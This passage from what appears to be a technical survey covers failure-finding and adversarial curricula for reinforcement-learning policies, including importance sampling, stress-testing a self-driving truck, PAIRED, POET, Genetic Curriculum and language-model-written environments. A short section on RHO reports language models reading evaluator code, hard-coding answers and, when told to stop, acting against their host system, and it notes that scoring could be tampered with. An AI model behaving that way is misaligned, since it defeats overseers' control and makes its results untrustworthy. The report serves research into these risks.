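p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all runs that failed

The estimate is correct on average for any Q that can select every scenario in which the policy might fail.

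Suppose 1% of layouts contain a narrow corridor, and the policy fails in a tenth of those and nowhere else. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 random runs, a tester expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. Suppose instead that the tester draws half of the runs from corridor layouts. These layouts are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so the tester gives each failure a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The tester expects 50 failures, which give an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%, compared with 100% for random testing.

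The same example shows how importance sampling can go wrong. Suppose the policy has a second flaw, unknown to the tester, that makes it fail in 0.2% of layouts without a corridor. The true failure rate is then

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00298

Each failure outside the corridors has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 failures inside them. The tester expects one such failure in 500 runs, but 37% of the time there is none. When there is none, the estimate is about 0.001, a third of the true rate, and nothing in the results shows that it is too low.

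Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure. In the example with two flaws, this means drawing 7% of the runs from corridor layouts, whereas a tester who only wanted to find a failure would draw all of them from there.

In practice the tester uses the predictor in place of the true f:

1. Draw a starting state at random and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw another.
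2. Run the agent from that state. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to the total.
3. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large random sample of starting states. This average requires no further runs.

If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the error cancels between steps 2 and 3, so only the relative risks matter, as in the search for a first failure.

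On the driving task, the method needed 750 episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. It could also rank the 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy, and the version it picked was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

Uesato and colleagues checked these estimates against 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid, which suggests that the predictor had not missed a major type of failure. Testers cannot make this check when a simulator is slow or failures are extremely rare, which is when they most need the method. A precaution that takes less computation is to run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but it does not catch flaws that the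 predictor misses and that are too rare for random testing to find.

### Trucks and robot arms

The experiments with humanoids and racing cars are from 2017 to 2019. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software chooses the truck's path using a hierarchy of rules. In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the car's perceived position. Larger errors are less likely, and the typical error grows with distance.

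They compared the adversary with a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use. The model generates whole sequences of position errors. The testers run each sequence, keep the 30% that bring the truck closest to the car, retrain the model on those, and repeat. This is similar to selection in a genetic algorithm, but the next batch comes from the retrained model rather than from crossover and mutation.

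The table shows the results after each method had trained for 1,000 episodes. The log-probability measures how plausible the errors were, and higher is better.

| Method | Test episodes | Collisions | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

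By the 3/n rule, the random tests show only that the collision rate is below about 0.15%. The trained adversary causes a collision almost every time, but its errors are much less plausible than the diffusion model's, even though its reward includes their likelihood. A probable reason is the large penalty for runs without a collision. In the tuning experiments, reducing this penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124 and lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72%. The adversary also kept repeating similar failures, with less variety than the diffusion model.

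A higher collision rate does not by itself make a set of tests better. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) also measures how well the generated failures match the common types of real failure and how much of the full range of real failures they cover.

Failure predictors also guide recent tests of robot models that follow written instructions, known as vision-language-action models. In *FATE-VLA*, the task is to pick up one of seven objects in a simulator. These models fail so often that the predictor can learn from the tested model itself and needs no weaker versions. After each test, the tester retrains it on all the results so far. One version of the method scores each candidate scene by

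α × predicted probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

The weight α rises from near 0 to 0.85, so the search explores first and later concentrates on likely failures. The table shows the share of 200 scenes in which each model failed with the best version of the method, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Model | Random scenes | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 60.0% |
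| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 97.5% |

*FATE-VLA* describes the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, although both figures are for the same model and only the choice of scenes differed.

Other testers of these models change the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also describes small patterned patches that an attacker places in the camera's view. These patches reduced task success by up to 100% and worked on physical robots as well as in simulation.

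### Training an adversary or evolving one

*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) lists both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms as ways to find critical driving scenarios. None of the experiments in this section ran both methods on the same policy with the same number of simulations, so the comparison below is based on how the methods work and on results from separate experiments.

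| | Trained adversary | Failure predictor | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training runs against each tested policy | Failure data, often left over from training | Rollouts for every generation |
| Gradients | Only for its own network | Only for its own network | None |
| Diversity | Tends towards one strategy | Depends on which failures it has learned | Needs an archive to prevent copies |
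| Output | A network that reacts during the run | A risky starting state | A list or a readable program |

A trained adversary takes a lot of computation to produce its first useful result, but little after that. When Warner and colleagues shifted the car's cut-in point by five metres in either direction, their adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs of each variant, with no further training. An evolutionary search produces individual scenarios and may have to start again when the setting changes. It suits layouts and combinations of faults, which don't need to react to anything during the run. For disturbances that must respond to the policy at every step, a trained adversary works better, unless the tester evolves programs with conditional rules.

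Evolved programs are much easier to read than learned adversaries. To interpret their adversary, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds shared patterns in data, to 300 of its failures. They sorted the patterns into three groups and converted each group back into a typical sequence of errors. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Like bloated programs, the sequences also contained useless parts. For example, a collision requires the car to appear too far left, but the adversary first made it appear too far right.

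A tester who has the policy's gradients can save many simulations, although neither a trained adversary nor an evolutionary search needs them. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested agents in Overcooked, a cooking game, by leaving up to three extra items, such as an onion or a dish, in the kitchen before the game began. They used recorded games and the policy's gradients to estimate how much each item would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions, without playing the game again. In one kitchen, an agent that normally scored 400 scored 36 with randomly placed items and 5 with items chosen using the estimates.

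The estimate assumes that the items stay where they are and do not otherwise change the course of the game, so the tester still has to run the selected scenarios. When there are too many combinations to calculate each item's effect separately, Wang and Liu suggest using the estimate as the fitness function of a search algorithm. A genetic algorithm could then screen thousands of kitchens with the gradient estimate and simulate only the most promising ones.

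## Training on the failures: adversarial curricula

In an adversarial curriculum, a tester trains a policy on the scenarios it fails and searches for new failures after each round, so the training scenarios change with the policy. The simplest version trains only on failures, and it can make a policy worse. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, trained a simulated two-legged robot only on randomly generated obstacle courses that it currently failed. The robot then failed 24.5% of new courses, compared with 10.2% when the same learning algorithm trained on ordinary random courses.

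### Why hard cases can stop learning

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected, but no action does so in a scenario where the policy always fails in the same way. Suppose the agent in the grid world runs out of time in every run of a maze and always gets a return of −0.5. Once its value function predicts −0.5, no run beats the prediction, so training has nothing to reinforce. Rare successes hardly help, because if the agent reaches the goal once in 1,000 runs, about 90% of 100-run batches contain no success. If it succeeds half the time, ten runs almost always include both outcomes, so training can compare them.

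An adversary that minimises the policy's return favours hopeless scenarios. Song and Schneider also trained robots with robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network pushes on the robot's body. They tried three settings for the adversary, but the robots failed 91% of the obstacle courses. Pinto and colleagues got good results with the same method on other tasks, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the designers limit the adversary's strength.

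The methods below all need some way to avoid scenarios that are too hard for the policy to learn to handle. Researchers often call the policy being trained the student, and whatever chooses its scenarios the teacher.

| Method | Where new scenarios come from | What keeps them within reach |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | A trained teacher | A second student has to do better than the first |
| Prioritized level replay | A random generator | Priority for scenarios whose outcome the student predicts badly |
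| ACCEL | Small changes to replayed scenarios | The same priority, and closeness to scenarios already in use |
| POET | Small changes to existing environments | A lower and an upper limit on reward |
| DEGen | A teacher that builds while the student explores | A score of zero for scenarios the student has never solved |
| Genetic Curriculum | Crossover between failed scenarios | Similarity between training scenarios |

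### PAIRED: a teacher and two students

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a teacher and two students, the protagonist and the antagonist. The protagonist is the policy the designers want to improve. One round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher places the agent on an empty grid, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. Both students play the finished maze several times.
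3. The teacher receives the estimated regret, the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, as its reward.
4. The antagonist receives the same reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.7 and the protagonist's average is −0.2, the teacher's reward is 0.9. This reward falls to zero when the protagonist matches the antagonist, so the teacher then has to build a slightly harder environment. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the mazes started with short routes and few obstacles and gradually became more complex.

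Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials. Students trained with a teacher that only minimised their return reached it in 10%, and students trained on random mazes never did. But in a later implementation by Mead and colleagues, agents trained on random mazes solved a test maze of the same name in 51% of runs.

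PAIRED's weak point is its teacher. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the teacher must set more than 169 parameters of a maze before it receives a single reward, which doesn't show which choices earned it. The teacher also tends to give the students a narrow range of designs. The students can also diverge, as they did on the car-racing task, where the protagonist never learned to drive around tracks. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus for varied choices and had the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which had already solved the tracks. With changes of this kind, PAIRED matched or exceeded the best methods that select from random scenarios.

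### Prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay uses a random generator instead of a trained teacher to supply scenarios, then stores the ones that seem most useful and returns to them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) scores each scenario by the errors in the student's value predictions during its last run there. These errors shrink when the student has mastered a scenario and predicts success, but also when a scenario is hopeless and the student has learned to predict failure. High scores therefore tend to go to scenarios between these extremes, and Jiang and colleagues found that the replayed scenarios became harder as training progressed.

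A score soon becomes outdated because the policy keeps changing. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes the remedy, which is to give some priority to scenarios that the student has not played recently. The probability of replaying scenario i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (share of i by score) + ρ × (share of i by staleness)

Staleness is the number of scenarios the student has played since it last played i, and ρ sets how much staleness counts. Mead and colleagues use ρ = 0.3, store 8,000 scenarios and replay stored ones half the time. They base the first share on rank, so the scenario with the second-highest score gets half the weight of the top-scoring one, and the scenario with the third-highest score gets a third of that top weight. The next table applies these settings to a store of three scenarios.

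| Scenario | Rank by score | Last played | Share by score | Share by staleness | Probability of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 scenario ago | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 2 scenarios ago | 27% | 10% | 22% |
| C | 3 | 17 scenarios ago | 18% | 85% | 38% |

The student plays C almost as often as A, although C has the lowest score. Suppose C is a dead end that the student learned to escape long ago but no longer can. Its low score dates from when the student succeeded, and only another run can correct it.

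*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that prioritized level replay significantly improved performance on unseen levels in ten of the 16 games in Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. This is good evidence that the choice of training scenarios matters, because the generator was the same with and without replay. But the method can only choose from levels the generator produces. If a fatal dead end appears once in 100,000 layouts, the student will seldom encounter one to replay.

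### ACCEL: mutating replayed scenarios

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds mutation to prioritized level replay. After the student replays a high-scoring scenario, the algorithm makes random changes to it, runs the student in the new version and stores that version if its score is high enough. In the grid world, a layout with four of the five fatal squares is one change away from the complete trap. The student has probably already practised on the incomplete version, so the complete trap is only slightly harder.

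This works well where small changes produce small steps in difficulty. In Sokoban, Mead and colleagues used mutations that add or remove one box and its storage place. They compared replay with and without mutation, using the same score (MaxMC) for both. Mutation raised the success rate from 14% to 64% on one hand-made test puzzle and from 0% to 29% on another.

### POET: environments paired with agents

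POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a 2019 algorithm, trains many agents at once, each in its own environment. It starts with one random agent in one random environment. After each round of training, it slightly mutates an existing environment and tests all the agents in the new one. A copy of the agent that does best is then assigned to the new environment and continues training there. Skills learned in one environment can therefore be the starting point for another. For example, an agent that has learned to climb stairs may be the best candidate for a course with high walls.

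POET rejects new environments that are too hard or too easy, which on the walking task means those where the reward is below 50 or above 300. Dennis and colleagues object that POET wastes computation by generating and testing many environments that it then discards, and that a person has to choose the reward limits.

POET produces specialists, which is the larger problem for a designer who wants one robust controller. Song and Schneider trained POET agents on obstacle courses and selected the one with the highest reward. It earned about 250 on the courses from its own training, similar to the result in the original POET paper, but only 25 on the full range of random courses, where it failed 85% of the time. Song and Schneider explain that POET divides the training among many agents, so each sees less data and less variety. They gave each method the same number of training steps, and POET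 might do better with more.

### DEGen: building the maze as the agent explores

A teacher that builds a complete maze in advance places many squares that the student never sees. These squares don't affect the run, but they make it harder for the teacher to learn which of its choices mattered. Mead and colleagues avoid this in DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) by leaving each part of the maze blank until the student looks at it.

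The student sees a five-by-five patch in front of it. Before it moves, the teacher fills every blank square in that patch with a wall, open floor, the goal, a key or a door. The student takes a step, more blank squares come into view, and the teacher fills those. The maximised negative advantage of a run is an average over its steps, so Mead and colleagues can split it up. After each choice, the teacher receives the part of the score that arises before its next choice:

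teacher's reward = (1/T) × the sum of the losses Gₜ over those steps

If the teacher places a wall that sends the student the wrong way, the teacher gets its reward within a few steps, whereas a PAIRED teacher gets a single reward for the whole maze when the run ends. The student chooses its moves partly at random, so it explores differently each time and the mazes become more varied.

Mead and colleagues compared DEGen with a teacher trained to maximise the same score but which built the whole maze in advance. That teacher's students solved 34% of the plain test mazes and 8% of those with a locked door, while DEGen's students solved more than 90% of both. Students trained on random mazes, with no teacher, also did much better than the students whose teacher built mazes in advance.

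DEGen makes the largest difference in big mazes. As the grid grows, a randomly placed door is less likely to block the only route to the goal, so random generators produce fewer mazes in which the student needs the key. The table shows the share of locked-door test mazes that students solved after training on grids of different sizes. All three methods use maximised negative advantage as their score.

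| Training grid | Replay | Replay and mutation | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

Training with DEGen took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 hours for replay and 6 for replay with mutation. On the two smaller grids, this much longer training brought little or no gain. DEGen also requires exact information about which parts of the world the student can see. This is easy to calculate in a grid, but it is much harder to determine which simulator settings affect a robot's camera image. Mead and colleagues suggest that a world model, a network that generates the observations, could eventually do this instead.

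### Genetic Curriculum

Song and Schneider's Genetic Curriculum uses a genetic algorithm to turn a few failures into many similar ones. Each scenario is a list of values that the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as the size of each obstacle or the time and severity of a motor fault. The lists can vary in length, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how many obstacles or faults a scenario can contain.

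Each epoch of training begins with a search:

1. The algorithm generates 100 random scenarios and runs the current policy in each.
2. It adds every scenario that the policy failed to the training set. Only these scenarios can become parents.
3. It replaces a random section of one parent with a random section of another, and repeats this until it has 100 children.
4. With a probability of 0.1, it mutates a child by replacing a section with newly generated values.
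5. It runs the policy in the children and returns to step 2, until the training set contains 100 scenarios, or 300 on two of the tasks.
6. The policy trains on this set for one epoch, and the next search starts from new random scenarios.

The two sections in step 3 can have different lengths. Suppose one parent is the course "stairs, pit, wall" and the other is "bump, bump, wide pit, stairs". Replacing "pit" in the first with "bump, wide pit" from the second gives "stairs, bump, wide pit, wall", which is longer than the first parent.

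The policy stays frozen during steps 1 to 5, so the search tests all candidates against the same policy. The search also needs only test runs, which take less computation than training and can run in parallel. POET, by contrast, trains every agent inside its evolutionary loop, so it wastes computation on agents that turn out to be useless.

### Which failures become parents

Song and Schneider write that shorter scenarios are more likely to become parents. The purpose is to keep the sections that cause the failure and lose the rest, like the limits on program size in genetic programming. But their printed formula does the opposite. For a failed scenario of length L, it gives the weight

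1 / (Lmax − L + 1)

where Lmax is the length of the longest scenario. The longest scenario gets a weight of 1/1, and shorter ones get less. With three failed scenarios of lengths 20, 25 and 30, the weights are 1/11, 1/6 and 1, so the longest becomes a parent 80% of the time and the shortest only 7%. A formula that fits the description would be

1 / (L − Lmin + 1)

which reverses these two percentages. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, repeats both the description and the original formula, so the error, if it is only a printing error, survived into his doctoral thesis.

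On the obstacle courses, the scenarios became 10 to 15 times longer during training. Song and Schneider take this as a sign that the algorithm needed more detailed scenarios to challenge a better policy. But if the program used the formula as printed, selection would have favoured long scenarios anyway, and some of the growth could be bloat.

### Failure rates on five tasks

Song and Schneider compared Genetic Curriculum with ordinary training and seven other methods, including POET and robust adversarial reinforcement learning. They tested each finished policy on 1,000 random scenarios for the obstacle courses and 2,500 for the other tasks. Hopper and Walker, two more legged robots, carry a load and fail if the load touches the ground. The table gives average failure rates.

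| Task | What varies | Ordinary training | Best of the other seven | Genetic Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker, obstacles | Stairs, pits and walls | 10.2% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Bipedal Walker, faults | One motor drops to 60–100% of its power | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Lunar Lander | One thruster drops to 60–100% of its power | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Walker | One motor drops to 75–100% of its torque | 4.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
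| Hopper | One motor drops to 75–100% of its torque | 13.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

Song and Schneider summarise this as a failure rate two to eight times lower than with ordinary training. The exact ratios range from 1.7 to 8.1, and three of the five are below 2. They trained each method ten times per task, but only three times on the Bipedal Walker tasks, where one training run took one to two weeks. The improvement is clear on the obstacle courses and Lunar Lander. On Walker and Hopper it is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

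On the obstacle courses, the failure rate fell by 61% while the average reward rose by only 4%, so a designer who tracked only the reward would have seen almost no progress.

These comparisons give each method the same amount of training but don't count the search's test runs. Song and Schneider ran a separate comparison on Lunar Lander that counted every simulator step. Genetic Curriculum fell behind ordinary training at first, because the search used some of the steps, but later overtook it and reached a better policy.

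### Similar failures teach more than random ones

Song and Schneider removed parts of the method and trained on the obstacle courses again to find out why it works. They also measured how similar the training scenarios were, using genetic distance, which is the fewest values one has to change, add or delete to turn one scenario into the next.

| Training scenarios | Failure rate | Average genetic distance |
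|---|---|---|
| Genetic Curriculum | 4.0% | 10.6 |
| Without mutation | 8.5% | 10.4 |
| Ordinary random scenarios | 10.2% | 22.7 |
| Without crossover | 17.6% | 20.9 |
| Random failures | 24.5% | 23.3 |
| One failure, repeated | 33.3% | 0 |

Genetic Curriculum does much better than ordinary training and the random-failure version does much worse, although both train only on scenarios that the policy fails. Song and Schneider attribute the difference to similarity. Crossover produces scenarios that share sections, so a skill learned in one is useful in the next. Similarity alone is not enough, because training on a single repeated failure gave the worst result. Removing mutation left the scenarios just as similar but less varied, and the failure rate doubled.

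The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, with few training runs and no error bars. Crossover may also help in other ways, such as by producing failures that are easier to learn from.

Song and Schneider also trained a new policy from scratch on scenarios that an earlier policy consistently failed, and the new policy learned to solve them. None of these scenarios was impossible, or even clearly harder than the rest, but the researchers found it difficult to obtain one policy that solved all the scenarios. A policy may therefore keep failing some scenarios because the skills they require conflict with other skills.

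### Where Genetic Curriculum runs into trouble

Genetic Curriculum doesn't check whether a scenario is solvable. This does little harm when a motor keeps at least 60% of its power, since the robot can probably still cope with most such faults. It would be a serious problem in the grid world, where the search would encounter about 8,000 unsolvable layouts for every fatal dead end. Every unsolvable layout would count as a failure and become a parent.

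The search also needs at least two failures to start from, because crossover needs two parents. Song and Schneider chose a population of 100 so that it would contain at least two or three failures. But at the 0.6% failure rate that the Lunar Lander policy finally reached, 100 random scenarios contain fewer than two failures 87% of the time. For a very reliable policy, a designer would have to find the first failures another way, for example with a failure predictor like the one Uesato and colleagues used.

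In his thesis, Song acknowledges that the test runs are costly and that the method can't regulate difficulty. His successor method, GEMS, trains policies for two-player games. It takes the results from the training runs themselves, which makes separate test runs unnecessary, and gives each scenario the weight

regret × (1 − result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Scenarios that the policy wins have a weight of zero, and losses count only if the estimated regret is high. GEMS estimates regret by positive value loss, however, and so takes on the weaknesses of that score.

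### Transfer to new traffic, and its price

A curriculum is useful only if the policy also improves in scenarios it did not train on. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, April 2026), a driving study, directly compares performance in scenarios the policy trained on with performance in scenarios it did not. The method starts from recorded traffic scenes and uses a diffusion model to generate the movements of the other vehicles. It selects the few vehicles whose paths are most likely to conflict and steers them towards a collision, with a penalty for unrealistic driving. An intensity parameter controls how strongly it steers them. In the proposed curriculum, the intensity starts low and rises from round to round as the policy improves.

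After fine-tuning, the driver had no collisions at intensity 1 on the scenes used for tuning. At intensity 2, its collisions on those scenes fell by 43%. On held-out scenes, collisions fell by between 30% and 37.5%, so some of the improvement carried over, but well over half of the collisions remained. Guo and colleagues don't give the collision counts behind these percentages, and a drop of 37.5% could be as small as eight collisions falling to five.

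The driver in this experiment was a planner that follows hand-written rules about lanes, so the result is only weak evidence about learned policies. Guo and colleagues also tested a partly learned driver, BITS, without fine-tuning it. At intensity 2, BITS collided half as often as the rule-based planner, but at much higher relative speeds (19.7 metres per second against 2.1).

The fine-tuning also affected ride comfort. Guo and colleagues report that mean acceleration rose by 27% on the tuning scenes and fell by 98% and 131% on the held-out scenes. They conclude that the planner evades known dangers aggressively and drives more conservatively in unfamiliar traffic. But average acceleration magnitude can't fall by more than 100%. Their chart shows these figures as improvements over the original planner, so a negative value may mean that acceleration got worse. If so, it roughly doubled on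 the held-out scenes, and the planner drove less smoothly in unfamiliar traffic.

Training on failures risks making an agent too cautious. An agent that meets pits beside every corridor may learn to avoid corridors, and the failure rate alone would not show this. But caution does not always reduce reward much. On Lunar Lander, the most fuel-efficient policy falls freely and fires its main engine at the last moment, so it crashes if the engine has lost power. A robust policy has to descend more slowly, yet the policies trained with Genetic Curriculum earned slightly more reward than those from ordinary training (273 against 265). Everett and colleagues' racing agents were also slower and safer with little loss of reward. Designers can detect excessive caution by measuring reward, speed or completion time in ordinary scenarios along with the failure rate.

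### Cycling and forgetting

If the teacher also keeps learning, the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker and a team of four defenders against each other in a simple game. The attacker sends units down ten lanes and chooses properties such as their health, speed and damage. Strong units require disproportionately more energy, so the attacker cannot send an unbeatable army. The defenders try to survive as long as possible.

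After 500 games, both sides had learned recognisable tactics. In 94% of games, the attacker sent units down both edges of the board at almost the same time. In 98%, it sent two units down the same lane in quick succession, which lets a sturdy unit shield a dangerous one. The defenders spread out over different lanes in 93% of games and gathered in one lane in 81%. Defenders that had trained against a random attacker spread out in only 13% of games, although their games lasted more than twice as long and so gave them more opportunities to do it.

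Hill describes a cycle in these tactics. The defenders learn to spread out against attacks on both edges, the attacker responds by concentrating on one lane, the defenders learn to gather there, and attacks on both edges become effective again. He illustrates this with a rising and falling curve of survival times, which is a sketch of the typical pattern, not data from a training run.

Hill also argues that the cycle prevents forgetting, because the attacker punishes the team for abandoning any defence. It is just as possible that the cycle causes forgetting, because the defenders get no practice at spreading out while the attacker concentrates on one lane, and they may have to relearn it each time. Hill could have tested this by running late defenders against early attackers, but did not. Nor did he run defenders from the two kinds of training against the same attackers, so the experiment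 shows that they behave differently but not that one team is more robust.

None of the experiments in this section measured forgetting directly, and a lower failure rate on random scenarios does not rule it out. On the obstacle courses, Genetic Curriculum reduced the number of failures per 1,000 tests from about 102 to 40. It may have solved 62 old failures and caused no new ones, or solved 90 and caused 28. To check for new failures, a designer can store the scenarios from every round of the curriculum, run each later policy in all of them, and count the ones that an earlier policy solved but the later one fails.

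## Environments written as code by language models

A language model can take the place of random mutation in genetic programming. The tester gives the model the code of a whole environment, along with the policy's results in it, and asks for a version that the policy will find harder. The search then treats the answer like any other mutated candidate:

1. The tester sends the model the environment's code, the policy's success rate and the rules that an edit must follow.
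2. The model returns edited code, often in several versions.
3. A checker rejects versions that crash or have no solution.
4. The simulator runs the policy in the rest, and the search keeps the version with the best score.

Suppose the results show that the agent in the grid world loses six steps in a dead end. A language model could respond by lengthening the dead end and adding a fault that stalls the agent whenever it moves left. Genetic programming needed two suitable parents, the right crossover and a lucky mutation to reach the same environment. A language model can also keep connected parts consistent. If it adds a locked door, it can put the key somewhere the agent can reach, whereas a crossover that copied only the door would make the maze unsolvable.

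However, such sensible edits may all resemble each other. A model asked to make a maze harder may add walls, longer corridors and locked doors, because mazes usually have these. The fatal dead end in the grid world is five squares in an otherwise easy layout, and random mutation is as likely to try those squares as any others. Each edit also requires a call to a large model, while a random mutation takes almost no computing time.

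To reduce guesswork, *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* has a language model propose the policy's possible weaknesses by comparing successful and failed episodes. The method validates these proposals before generating environments from them, and keeps only the environments that expose the weakness but are still learnable.

Letting the model run its own tests creates another risk. *RHO* (2026), which uses language models to mutate robot control programs, notes that a model limited to a single response has to edit without seeing how the program behaves. A model that can run tests and inspect the simulator avoids this, but it can also read the evaluator's code or hard-code answers for particular trials. In preliminary runs, one model that was told to stop instead acted against the system it was running on. A model that edits environments with the same access could make a policy fail by tampering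 with the scoring.

### COvolve: two designers in a zero-sum game

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use a language model to write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. The environment designer tries to lower the policies' success rate and the policy designer tries to raise it. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy designer writes several edited versions of an existing policy. The one that does best in the newest environment joins the collection.
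2. Every policy in the collection runs in every environment so far, for 100 episodes each.
3. A solver uses the results to compute a mixture of policies, which assigns each policy a probability.
4. The environment designer writes several edited versions of the newest environment. The one in which the mixture succeeds least often joins the collection.

The mixture keeps earlier policies in play and is meant to prevent forgetting. If policy i has success rate mᵢⱼ in environment j, the solver

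chooses the probabilities pᵢ to maximise the minimum over j of Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ

This is the policy's strategy in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 100% | 20% |
| Newer policy | 40% | 80% |
| Equal mixture | 70% | 50% |
| One third older, two thirds newer | 60% | 60% |

The newer policy alone has a worst success rate of 40%, and the last mixture raises this to 60%. But the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so in world 2 it draws the older policy a third of the time and then usually fails. The mixture preserves old policies but doesn't combine their skills in a single controller.

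Sygkounas and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in three domains: mazes with keys and doors, a flat arena where a disc must steer around obstacles, and city driving in the CARLA simulator. The mazes grew from empty grids to layouts where the agent must fetch several keys in the right order. For driving, the prompt allows "exactly ONE structural change" per edit, such as adding one behaviour or changing the logic of one component. The model added cars that jut into the lane, leading cars that tap their brakes, and an invisible second gate behind the stop line that penalises drivers who set off too early.

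An adversary that minimises success would normally tend to produce impossible environments. To prevent this in the mazes, a search program checks that a route exists, and if there is none, the environment tries up to 1,000 layouts. In the arena, the check also accounts for the size of the disc. Driving has no equally simple test, so the designer must keep some safeguards in the code, including one that restarts stalled traffic. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret in future work. *SPADE* (2026) already rewards a language model for writing environments with high estimated regret, but the agent in those environments is the same language model, solving reasoning tasks.

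During the main run, the newest policies did worse in earlier environments, while the mixture performed as well as before. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in standard environments that the designer had not written. The table gives average success rates over two runs of the whole process.

| Test environment | Newest policy | Equal mixture | Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
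| Maze with one key and door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in a new town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The Nash mixture beats the newest policy only on the road, and two runs are too few to be sure of a nine-point difference. The standard mazes are also much simpler than the evolved ones, so these results show only that the policies can handle easier worlds.

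Each evolved environment was chosen because the current mixture did badly in it, so the environments expose failures. But Sygkounas and colleagues report success rates, not the number of distinct failures. They also did not compare the language model with random program mutation, so the experiment can't show which finds failures faster.

The policies also differ from most learned controllers. The best maze policy is a readable planning program based on A*, and in the driving task, the environment designer's prompt includes the policies' code. A neural network's weights would be much less informative to the designer. Sygkounas and colleagues trained neural networks directly on some of the evolved mazes, where the networks scored close to zero. But one of the two learning algorithms solved only 12% of episodes in the first maze, so poor training settings may explain part of the low scores.

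### Dreaming in Code: stepping stones in a survival game

Mitsides and colleagues' method, DiCode, uses a language model to write worlds for training a neural network agent to play Craftax. In this survival game, players gather resources, craft equipment and fight their way down through dungeon floors. A generated world can contain any blocks and creatures, give the agent equipment, and change rules such as how much damage monsters do.

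DiCode starts with four hand-written worlds, in which the agent has to collect coal, defeat a zombie, make a pickaxe, or eat, drink and sleep. It creates each new world from a parent that the agent solves at least half the time. A parent that already has offspring qualifies only if the agent solves them less than a quarter of the time, so DiCode returns to worlds where earlier attempts at a next step were too hard. It chooses among the qualifying parents in proportion to learnability, so a world with a 50% success rate is almost three times as likely to be picked as one with 90%.

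DiCode gives the language model a description of the parent world and the agent's success rates, including those for individual skills. The model describes a new world in words and then writes the code for it. DiCode runs each world briefly and discards any that crash, because repairing them took more computation than it was worth. In one case, the agent had learned to make iron armour in a world with supplies and a workstation nearby. For the new world, the model removed both and extended the goal.

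Mitsides and colleagues trained each agent for 2 billion steps and tested it in 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. The table shows the average return for DiCode, versions of it with one part changed, and ordinary training.

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| DiCode, with a 235-billion-parameter model | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
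| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training, no curriculum | 41.59 |
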